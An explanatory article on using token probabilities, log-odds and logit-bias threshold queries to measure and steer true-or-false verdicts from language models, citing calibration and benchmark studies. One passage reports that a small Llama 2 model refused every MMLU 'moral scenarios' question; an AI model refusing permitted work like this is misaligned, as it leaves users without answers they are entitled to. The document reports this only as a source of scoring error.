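# Using token probabilities to diagnose and steer true-or-false answers from language models

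## What a language model's token probabilities are

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. When a user asks the model whether a claim is true or false, its reply is selected using those probabilities. A reply of "True" looks the same whether "False" was very unlikely or almost as likely. People use these one-word verdicts to check facts, grade answers and sort documents. The probabilities show them how close the model came to giving the opposite verdict, and can reveal the effect of rewording the question even when the verdict doesn't change.

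### From text to probabilities

The units in which a model reads and writes are tokens. A token is often a whole word and sometimes only part of one. After processing the input, the network computes one score for each token in its vocabulary. This score is the token's logit, a real number that may be negative and has no fixed upper limit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results:

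P(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(v))

Here z(t) is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials add up to about 7.5, of which "all" contributes 3.32, so "all" gets a probability of 0.44 and the others get 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit, for example, would multiply both the numerator and the denominator by exp(10) and leave the probabilities unchanged.

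To produce a longer text, the model repeats this process, adding each new token to the input for the next prediction. Classification needs only one prediction. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the model receives the unfinished sentence "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:", and we compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. For a true-or-false question, we compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" at the answer position, which is the place in the output where the verdict is expected.

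Interfaces that expose these numbers usually report the natural logarithm of the probability, the log-probability or logprob. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for programmers, explains the scale: a logprob of 0.0 means 100%, every other value is negative, and exponentiating a logprob gives the probability back. A logprob of −0.11 is thus about 90%, −0.69 is 50% and −4.6 is 1%. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

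ln P(t) = z(t) − L, where L = ln Σ exp(z(v))

L is a normalising term with the same value for every token at a given position. *JET* (2026), a paper that scores candidate answers by their token probabilities, writes the logprob in this form after subtracting the largest logit from every logit. The subtraction doesn't change the result and keeps the exponentials from overflowing, so it is worth copying in any home-made calculation.

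### Greedy and sampled output

A decoding rule then picks one token from the distribution. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up in about one draw in five.

A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how random the sampling is. The software divides every logit by τ before it applies the softmax. Values below 1 widen the differences between logits and make the most likely token more probable, while values above 1 do the opposite. In the four-word example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 at τ = 1, 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and 0.95 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 10 it falls to 0.27, close to the 0.25 of an even split. As τ approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 1, which is why programmers use "temperature 0" to mean greedy decoding.

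For a true-or-false question, greedy decoding shows only which answer is more probable. It outputs "True" when "True" has 51% and "False" has 49%, and also when "True" has 99.9%. Repeating the run a hundred times would not tell the two cases apart. Repeated sampling at τ = 1 would, because "False" would appear in about half of the runs in the first case and about one in a thousand in the second.

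### Log-odds, margin and P(True)

A single number captures how far apart the two answers are. Writing out both logprobs gives

ln P(True) = z(True) − L

ln P(False) = z(False) − L

and subtracting one from the other removes L:

m = ln P(True) − ln P(False) = z(True) − z(False)

The quantity m is the log-odds of "True" against "False". It is positive when "True" is more probable, negative when "False" is, and zero when they are equally probable. It depends only on these two tokens, so their logprobs are enough to compute it without the full list of logits. The absolute value of m is the margin, which is how far m would have to move to reach the point where the verdict flips.

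The log-odds convert into a probability that considers only the two answers:

P(True) = exp(z(True)) / (exp(z(True)) + exp(z(False))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

The expression on the right is the sigmoid function of m.

| Log-odds m | P(True) | Odds of True to False |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 20 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 148 to 1 |

Reversing the sign of m changes P(True) to 1 − P(True), so m = −3 gives a P(True) of 0.05. If "True" and "False" account for all the probability, the 51% verdict above has a margin of 0.04 and the 99.9% verdict has a margin of 6.9.

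Log-odds are better than probabilities for comparing effects, because probabilities are compressed near 0 and 1. If the two answers are tied, an edit to the question that adds 1 to m raises P(True) from 0.50 to 0.73. If m starts at 5, the same edit raises P(True) only from 0.993 to 0.998, even though the difference between the logits changes by the same amount.

Sampling at temperature τ replaces m with m/τ. Among samples that answer "True" or "False", a verdict with m = 1 comes out "True" 73% of the time at τ = 1, 88% at τ = 0.5 and 99.3% at τ = 0.2. Agreement among samples at a low temperature therefore exaggerates the margin, and anyone who estimates m by counting samples has to correct for τ.

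P(True) has a blind spot as well. If "True" has 3% and "False" 1%, P(True) is a respectable 0.75, while 96% of the probability lies on other tokens, some of which may be spelling variants of the same two answers. (The name P(True) goes back to Kadavath and colleagues, who in 2022 had models classify their own proposed answers as true or false.)

### Three readings of the number

An example in OpenAI's guide shows that a high probability may prove little. The model gpt-4o received a short article on the mathematician Ada Lovelace and had to output True or False according to whether the article held enough information to answer a given question fully. For a question about Lovelace and Charles Dickens, it output "False" with a probability of 99.14%. For a question about the concepts she developed with Charles Babbage, it output "True" with a probability of 99.59%, which puts the log-odds at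 5.5 or more, because "False" had at most the remaining 0.41%. The guide classes both questions as only partially covered by the article. According to the guide, the probability measures the model's certainty in its classification and doesn't establish whether the classification is right.

The softmax gives the probability that this model, given exactly this text and sampled at τ = 1, writes a particular token next. That would hold even for a network with random weights. Users tend to want one of two other things from the number. One is an accuracy rate, such as the share of answers given at 90% that are right. If that share is 90%, and the match holds at other levels too, the model is well calibrated on that set of questions. The other is the probability that a particular claim is true. Both depend on facts about the world or about a set of questions, and neither follows from the softmax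 formula.

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses a biased coin to show how a token probability can differ from the probability of the event it describes. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues text about coin tosses will reproduce how often people write "heads", which may have little to do with this coin. A model tuned to predict the toss correctly as often as possible should answer "heads" every time, so its token probability for "heads" should be 100%, although it will be right only 60% of the time. On this argument, a gap between token probability and accuracy is expected in a model tuned to give the best answer, and calling it a calibration failure is a category error.

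Human text adds further distortions. Wagner and Abend cite earlier work in which language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. They also point out that if a tenth of the population believes the Earth is flat, a faithful model of what people say would give that answer a tenth of the probability. That could be an excellent estimate of how likely someone is to say it, even though it is absurd as an estimate of whether the Earth is flat.

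Even a perfectly calibrated score can be a poor guide to whether a single claim is true. For example, a hundred claims might all receive a P(True) of 0.80, and eighty of them might be true. A well-informed person might assign a probability of 0.99 to half of the claims and 0.61 to the other half. These probabilities average 0.80, but the score doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants the probability of an event should have the model state it in its output instead of using token probabilities, though they concede that current models often do this badly. Their argument is strong against reading a token probability of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the claim is true, but weaker against using token probabilities to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026)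 tested how well different signals separated right from wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in four non-reasoning models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rescaled answer-token probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80, and the models' stated confidence scored between 0.51 and 0.68. The token probabilities therefore carried some information about correctness, whatever the models were trained to do. Such rankings hold only within one model. Together AI, which serves models to developers, warns in its documentation that a 0.7 from one model is not equivalent to a 0.7 from another.

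### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

The guarantee above contained the words "given exactly this text", and what that text includes depends on the kind of model.

A base model has gone through pretraining only, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing. The only text before the verdict is what the user supplies, so the user has to make "True" or "False" a natural continuation, for instance by ending the input with "Answer:". Pretraining penalises the model by −ln P for the token that came next, and this cross-entropy loss discourages overconfidence. Suppose that on some group of true-or-false questions a model puts 0.9 on answers that are right 70% of the time, and 0.1 on the alternative. Its average loss is 0.76. Changing these probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3 would cut the loss to 0.61. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained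 on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that pretraining should make such easy improvements, and they report that base models are typically well calibrated at the level of the next token, which is the level that matters for a one-token verdict. They prove that perfect calibration is equivalent to having no improvements of this particular kind left to make. It is an assumption, though a plausible one, that training finds these improvements.

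Instruction-tuned models are base models trained further on instructions paired with suitable responses. Developers usually then add a stage that rewards outputs people prefer. When a user asks such a model a true-or-false question, the input starts with a system prompt, which the operator's software adds before the user's text. Jurafsky and Martin mention one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that runs to 1,700 words. The question follows, with markers that separate the speakers, and the input ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. All of this text affects the logits, including the parts the user never sees.

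The extra training also changes the shape of the distribution. Each reward depends on a single output, so a model earns the most reward by putting all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, although developers add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five providers on multiple-choice questions. Many of the instruction-tuned models consistently put nearly all the probability on a single answer label, though Mistral's models were a notable exception. Nakkiran and colleagues tested one Mistral model at different stages of training. It was still fairly well calibrated after supervised instruction tuning, which uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, but lost that calibration after preference training. Their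 test concerned the meaning of whole-sentence answers, so it is only indirect evidence about one-token verdicts.

Reasoning models write out a stretch of working, often a long one, before they answer, and the verdict's probability depends on that working too. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the relation, which in words is

P(verdict | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(verdict | question, reasoning)

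with the sum running over every reasoning text the model might produce. A logprob at the answer position supplies only the last factor, for the one text that the model happened to write. Say that 70% of a model's reasoning texts lead to "True" with probability 0.999 and the other 30% lead to "False" with probability 0.999. Every single run shows a margin of 6.9. Across runs the probability of "True" is about 0.70, a margin of 0.85.

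Kumaran describes the answer-position distribution in reasoning models as "heavily saturated" because most of the uncertainty is resolved during the reasoning, before the answer token. Müller and colleagues found that this varied by model. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral converged on one option early in their reasoning and gave it almost all the probability, whereas DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 explored several options and kept their answer probabilities spread out. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on Qwen3, which Kumaran also tested, though in a version with 235 billion parameters, while the models in Müller and colleagues' comparison went up to 70 billion. Müller and colleagues suspect that the providers' training methods explain the difference between models, but those methods are not public and the comparison was observational.

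## Reading the competing answers behind a verdict

When a model gives its verdict without reasoning first, "True" and "False" compete at the answer position. Reading that competition from the logprobs takes five steps:

1. Write a prompt that names the permitted answers and leaves one slot for the verdict. OpenAI's prompt for the Ada Lovelace questions, for instance, told the model to output the word "True" or the word "False" and nothing else.
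2. Request the most likely tokens at the answer position, with their logprobs.
3. Convert each logprob to a probability and add up the spellings of each answer. The total is that answer's mass. (Adding the logprobs themselves would multiply the probabilities.)
4. Subtract both answer masses from 1 to get the leftover mass. It includes everything too improbable to appear on the list.
5. Compute the log-odds, m = ln M(True) − ln M(False), where M is the answer mass, and P(True) = M(True) / (M(True) + M(False)).

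These invented numbers show why the third step matters:

| Token | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.34 | −1.08 |
| False | 0.31 | −1.17 |
| false | 0.12 | −2.12 |
| true | 0.03 | −3.51 |
| all others together | 0.20 | |

"True" is the most likely token, so greedy decoding prints "True". But False has the larger answer mass, at 0.31 + 0.12 = 0.43 against 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 for True, so m = −0.15 and P(True) = 0.46. Comparing only the two capitalised tokens would give m = 0.09 and P(True) = 0.52. Either way the margin is tiny, which suggests that the model has hardly any preference.

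In a case like this, temperature can change which answer is sampled more often, because low temperatures favour an answer with most of its probability on one spelling. Among samples that answer True or False, the example yields True 46% of the time at τ = 1 but 51% at τ = 0.5. The rule that temperature turns m into m/τ is exact only when each answer has a single spelling.

The leftover mass cannot reverse a verdict if it is smaller than the gap between the top two answers, as Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. In their illustration, one answer has a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms for the weaker answer, that answer would reach only 0.45. In the invented example, the leftover mass is 0.20 and the gap is 0.06, so the verdict could be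 reversed. Depending on what the other tokens mean, P(True) could be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.57.

Some experiments deliberately discard the leftover probability mass. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge short factual statements and removed every token except "Yes" and "No" before sampling. This gave them a clean binary signal for studying the models' internal activations. In a diagnosis, the same restriction would hide whether a model was about to refuse or to answer.

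Different tokens in the list can look identical on screen, usually because one has a leading space. In one of OpenAI's examples, which classifies news headlines, "Technology" appears twice, once with a probability of about 100% and once with a logprob of −18.75. The bytes that the interface returns for each output token show the difference. Another headline produced "Polit", presumably the start of "Politics". The probability of a fragment like that counts toward an answer only if its continuation completes the answer. The list is usually long enough for short answers. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, consistently found the answer labels among the 20 tokens that OpenAI's interface returns for GPT-4o. Some interfaces return no probabilities, so the user has to estimate them.

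### Surface-form competition

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the problem of divided spellings in *Surface Form Competition*. They observed that a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, so different ways of expressing one answer take probability from each other. Their example asks what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, with options including "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". The model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", a good answer that isn't listed. That leaves little for the rare phrase "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can receive a higher probability. They noted that strings differing only in capitalisation compete in the same way, as "True" and "true" do.

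To correct for this, they divided each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short generic text such as "the answer is:". An answer then scores well if the question made it more likely, even if its wording is rare. Across 16 test sets, this score was the best or tied for best of those they compared in 62.5% to 87% of cases, depending on the GPT-2 or GPT-3 model.

The evidence that competition between wordings explains the gain is weaker. Holtzman and colleagues tested this explanation by reversing the cause-and-effect questions in one dataset, so that the model scored the same sentence after each option and no rival wordings were involved. If competition had been holding back plain probability scoring, its accuracy should have improved. Accuracy rose in four of the eight models, stayed level in one, and fell slightly in three, including the two largest. They suspect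 that the reversed sentences were less natural, which might have hidden some of the benefit.

For true-or-false questions, summing the probabilities of an answer's different wordings is simpler than dividing, as Holtzman and colleagues' correction does. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a full sum requires knowing every synonym of an answer, which is rarely possible for a phrase like "whirlpool bath". But "True" and "False" have only a few common spellings. Holtzman and colleagues' correction also did little for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Only with the largest GPT-3 model did it do better than always giving the most common answer.

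Naming the permitted answers in the prompt reduces the probability that the model gives to other answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured this with six models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. With neither the question nor the options in the prompt, the permitted answers had 0% of the probability on average. Listing the options alone raised this to 67%. Adding the question raised it by only about 3 points but raised accuracy by about 12 points.

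A high answer mass therefore shows that the model is following the answer format, but it is poor evidence that the verdict is right. In GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, two older models without instruction tuning, prompts with higher answer mass on MMLU tended to have lower accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.84 in both). In FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which had received further training, answer mass and accuracy had an almost perfect positive correlation.

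### What the other tokens mean

If the leftover mass is large enough to matter, the next step is to look at the tokens in it.

| What appears at the answer position | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all mass on the two answers, small margin | A near tie | Treat the verdict as undecided |
| "Neither", "Unknown", "Partly" | A third answer that the prompt rules out | Permit it and run the prompt again |
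| "I", "As", "Sorry", "It" | The start of a refusal or a hedge | Generate the whole reply and read it |
| A space, line break, quotation mark, asterisks or "Answer" | Formatting before the verdict | Read the later position where the verdict appears |
| "Vrai" or "Falsch" | An answer in another language | Add it to the mass of the matching answer |

The token "I" is the hardest to interpret because it could begin "I can't judge that" or "I believe this is true", and only the tokens that follow show which. "Neither" may well be correct, since some claims are neither true nor false. Researchers have studied how models represent such claims.

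A verdict can be close because the model learned two conflicting facts in training, but the list of competing answers doesn't show this. A P(True) of 0.5 looks the same whether the model learned both facts or nothing about the subject. Asking the model an open question can distinguish the two cases.

The blog post *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* examines competing answers for the height of Mount Bartle Frere in Queensland. A 2016 survey put the mountain at 1,611 metres, but some government websites still give the older figure of 1,622. After GPT-3.5 had written "1," in a sentence about the height, it gave "611" a probability of 75% and "622" a probability of 24%. The next most likely candidate had 0.13%. This concentration on two answers suggests that the model had learned both figures, since a model that was guessing would presumably spread its probability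 over many numbers.

GPT-4o gave a probability of 99.3% to "611", for the newer height, and 0.7% to "622", for the older one. In 500 runs at temperature 1, it answered with the newer height 494 times and the older one 6 times. Adding an irrelevant sentence before the prompt, which said that a bank account held $1,622, lowered the probability of "611" to 32.1% and raised that of "622" to 67.9%. The log-odds of "611" over "622" fell from 5.0 to −0.7. This is a single example, and the same trick did not work on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it shows that a log-odds margin of 5 can disappear when the model has learned a rival answer and the prompt happens to contain it.

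### How spaces and templates move the slot

Most tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, attach a space to the word after it, so " True" with a leading space and "True" without one are separate tokens with separate logits. If a prompt ends in "Answer:", a base model will normally continue with the spaced version. If there is a space after the colon, the model has to continue from a lone space token, which rarely comes before a word in training data. The probabilities can then change even though the prompt looks the same.

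*Mind the Gap* (2025) measured a closely related effect on MMLU by scoring the answer letters with and without the space in the same token. Every model was more accurate when the space and the letter shared a token, and the difference was statistically significant for all but Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B. The choice also changed which model ranked first, and it changed one model's calibration error by a factor of about four. True-or-false prompts have the same weakness, so it is safest to end the prompt without a trailing space and to include both forms of each word in the sum.

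Chat templates, the markers that separate the speakers in a conversation, can move the verdict to a later position. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 chat models always began their replies with a space token, so the verdict was the second token. Gemma 7B usually repeated the word "Answer:" before giving a letter, which made the verdict the third token. Reading the first token of either model would still have given a probability for each letter, but at a position where the model was about to write something else.

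One practical check is to generate a few complete replies with the exact template and read the logprobs where the verdict appears in each. Another option is prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply for it, such as "Answer:", so that the verdict has to come next. The prefilled words become part of the input and may influence the verdict.

### When the first token and the written answer disagree

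Several benchmarks score models by the first token alone. To find out how often this gives a different result from reading the reply, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested six instruction-tuned models on MMLU and on 414 survey questions about public issues. They used four instructions of varying strictness for the survey questions and shuffled the answer options ten times. For each question, they compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the option chosen in the written reply. They extracted the written choices from the survey answers with a classifier they had trained on hand-labelled replies. It was right 99% of the time in their tests.

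On the survey questions, the two methods disagreed up to 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and as little as 13.3% for the largest. The MMLU results, from an instruction to give only a single letter, were as follows:

| Model | Disagreement | Accuracy from the written reply | Accuracy from the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
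| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Refusals caused part of the disagreement. The smallest Llama 2 model refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, but its first-token probabilities still yielded a letter each time. Examples in the prompt could also distort the first token. When the instruction included a sample answer ending in "Answer: C", first-token scoring gave C as the largest Llama 2 model's answer about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread much more evenly.

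The design suggests that checking the leftover mass would have caught many of these cases. The models used greedy decoding, so the first token of each reply was the most probable one. If that token was the letter of the model's choice, the two methods had to agree unless the model later contradicted itself. Most disagreements must therefore come from replies that began with something else, where a token outside the options was at least as probable as the best letter.

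Reading the answer at the wrong token position can make a model seem more easily swayed by wording than it is. In *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues shuffled the answer options and measured how much the answers varied, using entropy, which is zero when the answer never changes. For Llama 2 7B, the entropy was 1.04 for first-token answers and 0.68 for written ones. For Mistral 7B, whose first tokens usually matched its written answers, both figures were 0.52.

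These models are from 2023 and early 2024, and the disagreement shrank as the Llama 2 models got larger, so current models may well be better at following an instruction to answer with one letter. They can still open a longer reply with a fixed phrase. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995 when solving school maths problems. Making it start with its twentieth most likely token, which had a probability of about 3 in 10 million, hardly changed its accuracy. The high probability of the first token reflected how the solution usually began and had little to do with the answer.

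The first token can mislead even when it matches a permitted answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) points out that "A" may be the article at the start of a sentence instead of option A. Similarly, "True" could begin "True or false depends on the definition". Limiting the reply to one token would hide this, so it's worth letting the model write a few more.

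Answers longer than one token are harder still, because the first token can be right even when the full answer is wrong. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) describes models that begin with "George Washington", the right answer, and continue to "George Washington Carver", the agricultural scientist. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), an intervention corrected the first token in 83% to 93% of failures but the full answer in only 31% to 38%. One-word verdicts avoid most of this problem, which is a good reason to ask for them.

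### Verdicts given after reasoning

A reasoning model's true-or-false answer can look almost certain even if it could still have gone either way a few sentences earlier, because the answer's probability depends on the reasoning already written.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows an extreme version with Qwen3-VL-8B, which handles images as well as text. The model reasoned and answered, then had to do both again with its earlier reasoning and answer still in view. The probability of its answer rose from noticeably below 100% in the first round to almost 100% in the second. In ordinary single-round responses to questions about images, the final answer tended to have a higher probability when the reasoning mentioned it more often, even when it was wrong.

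In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5, a model that is now several generations old, to locate the uncertainty in a response. The model first wrote one response to a question, usually with its reasoning. At each position in that response, they considered up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5% and had the model write 30 new continuations from each token. A second model extracted the final answers, giving a weighted distribution of answers for every position. A forking token is one that changes this distribution sharply.

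One question required identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. At first, the continuations most often ended in the correct answer, Robin Tunney. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", and from then on almost all of them ended in Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. Confidence was about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last. Some forks were in less obvious places, such as in one maths problem where the final answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by".

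Such forks are more common in some tasks than in others. Bigelow and colleagues found at least one abrupt change in 63% of responses to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% of responses to MMLU questions and none of the responses to a coin-flip puzzle. They conclude that language models are often a single token away from a very different answer. That may not hold for true-or-false questions, since the coin-flip puzzle also has only two possible answers. They tested only one model, on about 30 questions per task.

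The method can find the step at which a verdict was decided, but it uses about a million tokens per question. If the goal is only to measure how uncertain the verdict is, sampling complete responses from the start and counting the answers takes fewer tokens. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared such sampling with P(True) on 1,500 factual questions, using a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. For P(True), the model judged whether its own answer was true, and they read the probability from the tokens. For sampling, they generated 16 responses and took the share that agreed with a given answer.

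P(True) was nearly always close to 0 or 1. It scored 0.596 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance, while sampling scored 0.825. The calibration error, a typical gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.700 for P(True) and 0.251 for sampling. The questions called for short factual answers, so the figures might differ for true-or-false claims. Matta and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which tends to exaggerate agreement among the samples.

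Sixteen samples give only a rough estimate of how often a model answers "True". If the actual rate is 70%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points with 16 samples and about 5 with 100. Some methods reduce the number of samples by stopping once the answers so far agree. Averaging the token probabilities within a single piece of reasoning would take even less computation, but *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that one such method was largely detecting the length of the reasoning.

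Prefilling a reasoning model's reply so that it must answer immediately makes it possible again to read the probabilities of the competing answers at a single token position. These probabilities describe the verdict the model gives without reasoning, which may differ from the one its users see.

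## Estimating the probabilities when an interface hides them

Comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False" directly requires logprobs. OpenAI's most capable models don't return them, so users have to infer P(True) from the answers alone. How much work this takes depends on which other settings the interface accepts.

### What the interfaces return

According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, supports neither logprobs nor custom temperatures. Under OpenAI's undated guide *Using GPT-6*, as it stood on 21 October 2026, developers can request logprobs from the other GPT-6 models only when the reasoning effort setting is "none", which switches reasoning off. Some models don't accept that value.

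| Model | Release date (2026) | Accepts effort "none" | Returns logprobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 9 July | Yes | Probably, with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | No | No |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | Yes | With reasoning off |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | Yes | With reasoning off |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November | No | Probably not |

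The entries with "probably" are inferences based on the assumption that the GPT-6 rule on logprobs also applies to GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2. OpenAI lists "none" among the reasoning efforts that GPT-5.6 supports. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models as of 22 November 2026, GPT-6.2 rejects "none".

The GPT-6 guide does not state a limit on the number of alternative tokens. In 2023, OpenAI allowed up to five per position. A developer in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* later got a request for 20 to work with GPT-4.1 nano.

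A test request is worthwhile before a large run because logprobs can go missing without an error. In the forum post *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports that both models returned an empty list of logprobs whenever Structured Outputs was on. This feature forces the reply into a fixed data format, so people who collect one-word verdicts are likely to use it.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and a user who runs the model on their own hardware can read every logit. Hosting companies may also return logprobs for these models. Together AI's undated page *Log probabilities*, as it appeared on 24 June 2026, gives examples of requesting them from Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning off.

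In an undated forum thread, *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin describes a failed request to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a reply explains that Google's OpenAI-compatible interface did not yet support logprobs. This is limited evidence about Gemini, because the model is now old and the reply concerns only that interface.

It is less clear whether current models accept a logit bias. The GPT-6 guide lists parameters that developers must remove when reasoning is on, and logit bias isn't among them. But in August 2025 Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, listed logit bias as unsupported with reasoning models. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user who tried each setting on gpt-5-chat-latest found that it rejected logprobs but accepted temperature and logit bias, which are enough to measure P(True) indirectly.

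### The threshold query

A logit bias can move a verdict, so it can also measure one: the bias needed to bring the two answers level is equal to the margin. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, turn this into a test of whether P(True) reaches a threshold t:

1. Ask for one of two single-token labels, one meaning True and the other False.
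2. Choose t and add the bias b = −ln(t / (1 − t)) to the logit of the True label.
3. Set the temperature to 0 and limit the reply to one token.
4. Read the label. True means that P(True) is at least t, and False means that it is lower.

Greedy decoding picks True when z(True) + b ≥ z(False), or equivalently when m ≥ −b. With the bias from step 2, this becomes m ≥ ln(t / (1 − t)). The right-hand side is the log-odds of t, so the condition holds exactly when P(True) ≥ t.

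For t = 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1, and ln 4 = 1.386, so b = −1.386. A claim with m = 2 (P(True) = 0.88) still comes out True because 2 − 1.386 is positive, but a claim with m = 1 (P(True) = 0.73) comes out False. Without the bias, both would come out True.

To keep the model from writing anything other than the two labels, Plaud and colleagues also add 50 to the logits of both. This leaves the difference between the two logits unchanged but multiplies each label's odds relative to any other token by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. At t = 0.8, the True label therefore gets a total bias of 48.614 and the False label gets 50.

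Forcing the model to choose a label hides how much probability it gave to other tokens. A request without the bias shows whether the model would have chosen a label on its own.

The query also compares only two tokens, so if the labels are the words "True" and "False", it ignores their other spellings. Plaud and colleagues used the letters A and B instead, but the models they tested often preferred one letter. Swapping the letters' meanings changed the probability of the same answer by an average of 23 percentage points in Mistral 7B, 20 in Llama 3.1 8B, 6 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 4 in Gemma 2 9B. The researchers therefore assigned the letters at random for each question, which evens out the preference across a dataset. For a single claim, it would be better to measure both assignments and average the log-odds.

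The method depends on greedy decoding. If the model samples at τ = 1, the claim with m = 2 comes out True only 65% of the time at t = 0.8, so a single answer no longer shows which side of the threshold the claim is on. GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow custom temperatures, so the method won't work on it as described even if it accepts a logit bias. If a bias of 50 also applied to reasoning tokens, it would presumably fill the reasoning with As and Bs.

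### One claim or a whole dataset

One threshold query shows only which side of t a claim is on. To find P(True) for a particular claim, the user can repeat the query in a binary search. Plaud and colleagues start with log-odds between −15 and 15 and halve the range each time. For a claim with m = 2, the search goes as follows:

| Query | Threshold (log-odds) | Output | Remaining range for m |
|---|---|---|---|
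| 1 | 0 | True | 0 to 15 |
| 2 | 7.5 | False | 0 to 7.5 |
| 3 | 3.75 | False | 0 to 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.875 | True | 1.875 to 3.75 |
| 5 | 2.813 | False | 1.875 to 2.813 |

After five queries, P(True) must be between 0.87 and 0.94. Eight queries would narrow the log-odds to a range about 0.12 wide.

Five queries per claim would mean 5,000 calls for a thousand claims, but one query per claim can be enough to learn about the model's overall behaviour. Each claim gets its own threshold, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A claim with a P(True) of 0.88 then has an 88% chance of coming out True, so the share of True outputs across the dataset estimates the average P(True). With a thousand claims, the standard error of this estimate is at most 0.016.

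If the user knows the correct answers, the same outputs can measure the quality of the probabilities. One common measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between P(True) and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. The one-query version works like this:

- If the claim is true and the output is False, the penalty is 2(1 − t).
- If the claim is false and the output is True, the penalty is 2t.
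- If the output is right, there is no penalty.

For a true claim with a P(True) of 0.8, only thresholds above 0.8 bring a penalty. One in five random thresholds is that high, and the penalty for those averages 0.2. The average penalty over all thresholds is therefore 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which equals the squared difference between 0.8 and 1. Plaud and colleagues prove that this equality holds for any P(True). The random thresholds add noise, but in their tests on language models the typical error in the Brier score stayed below 0.007.

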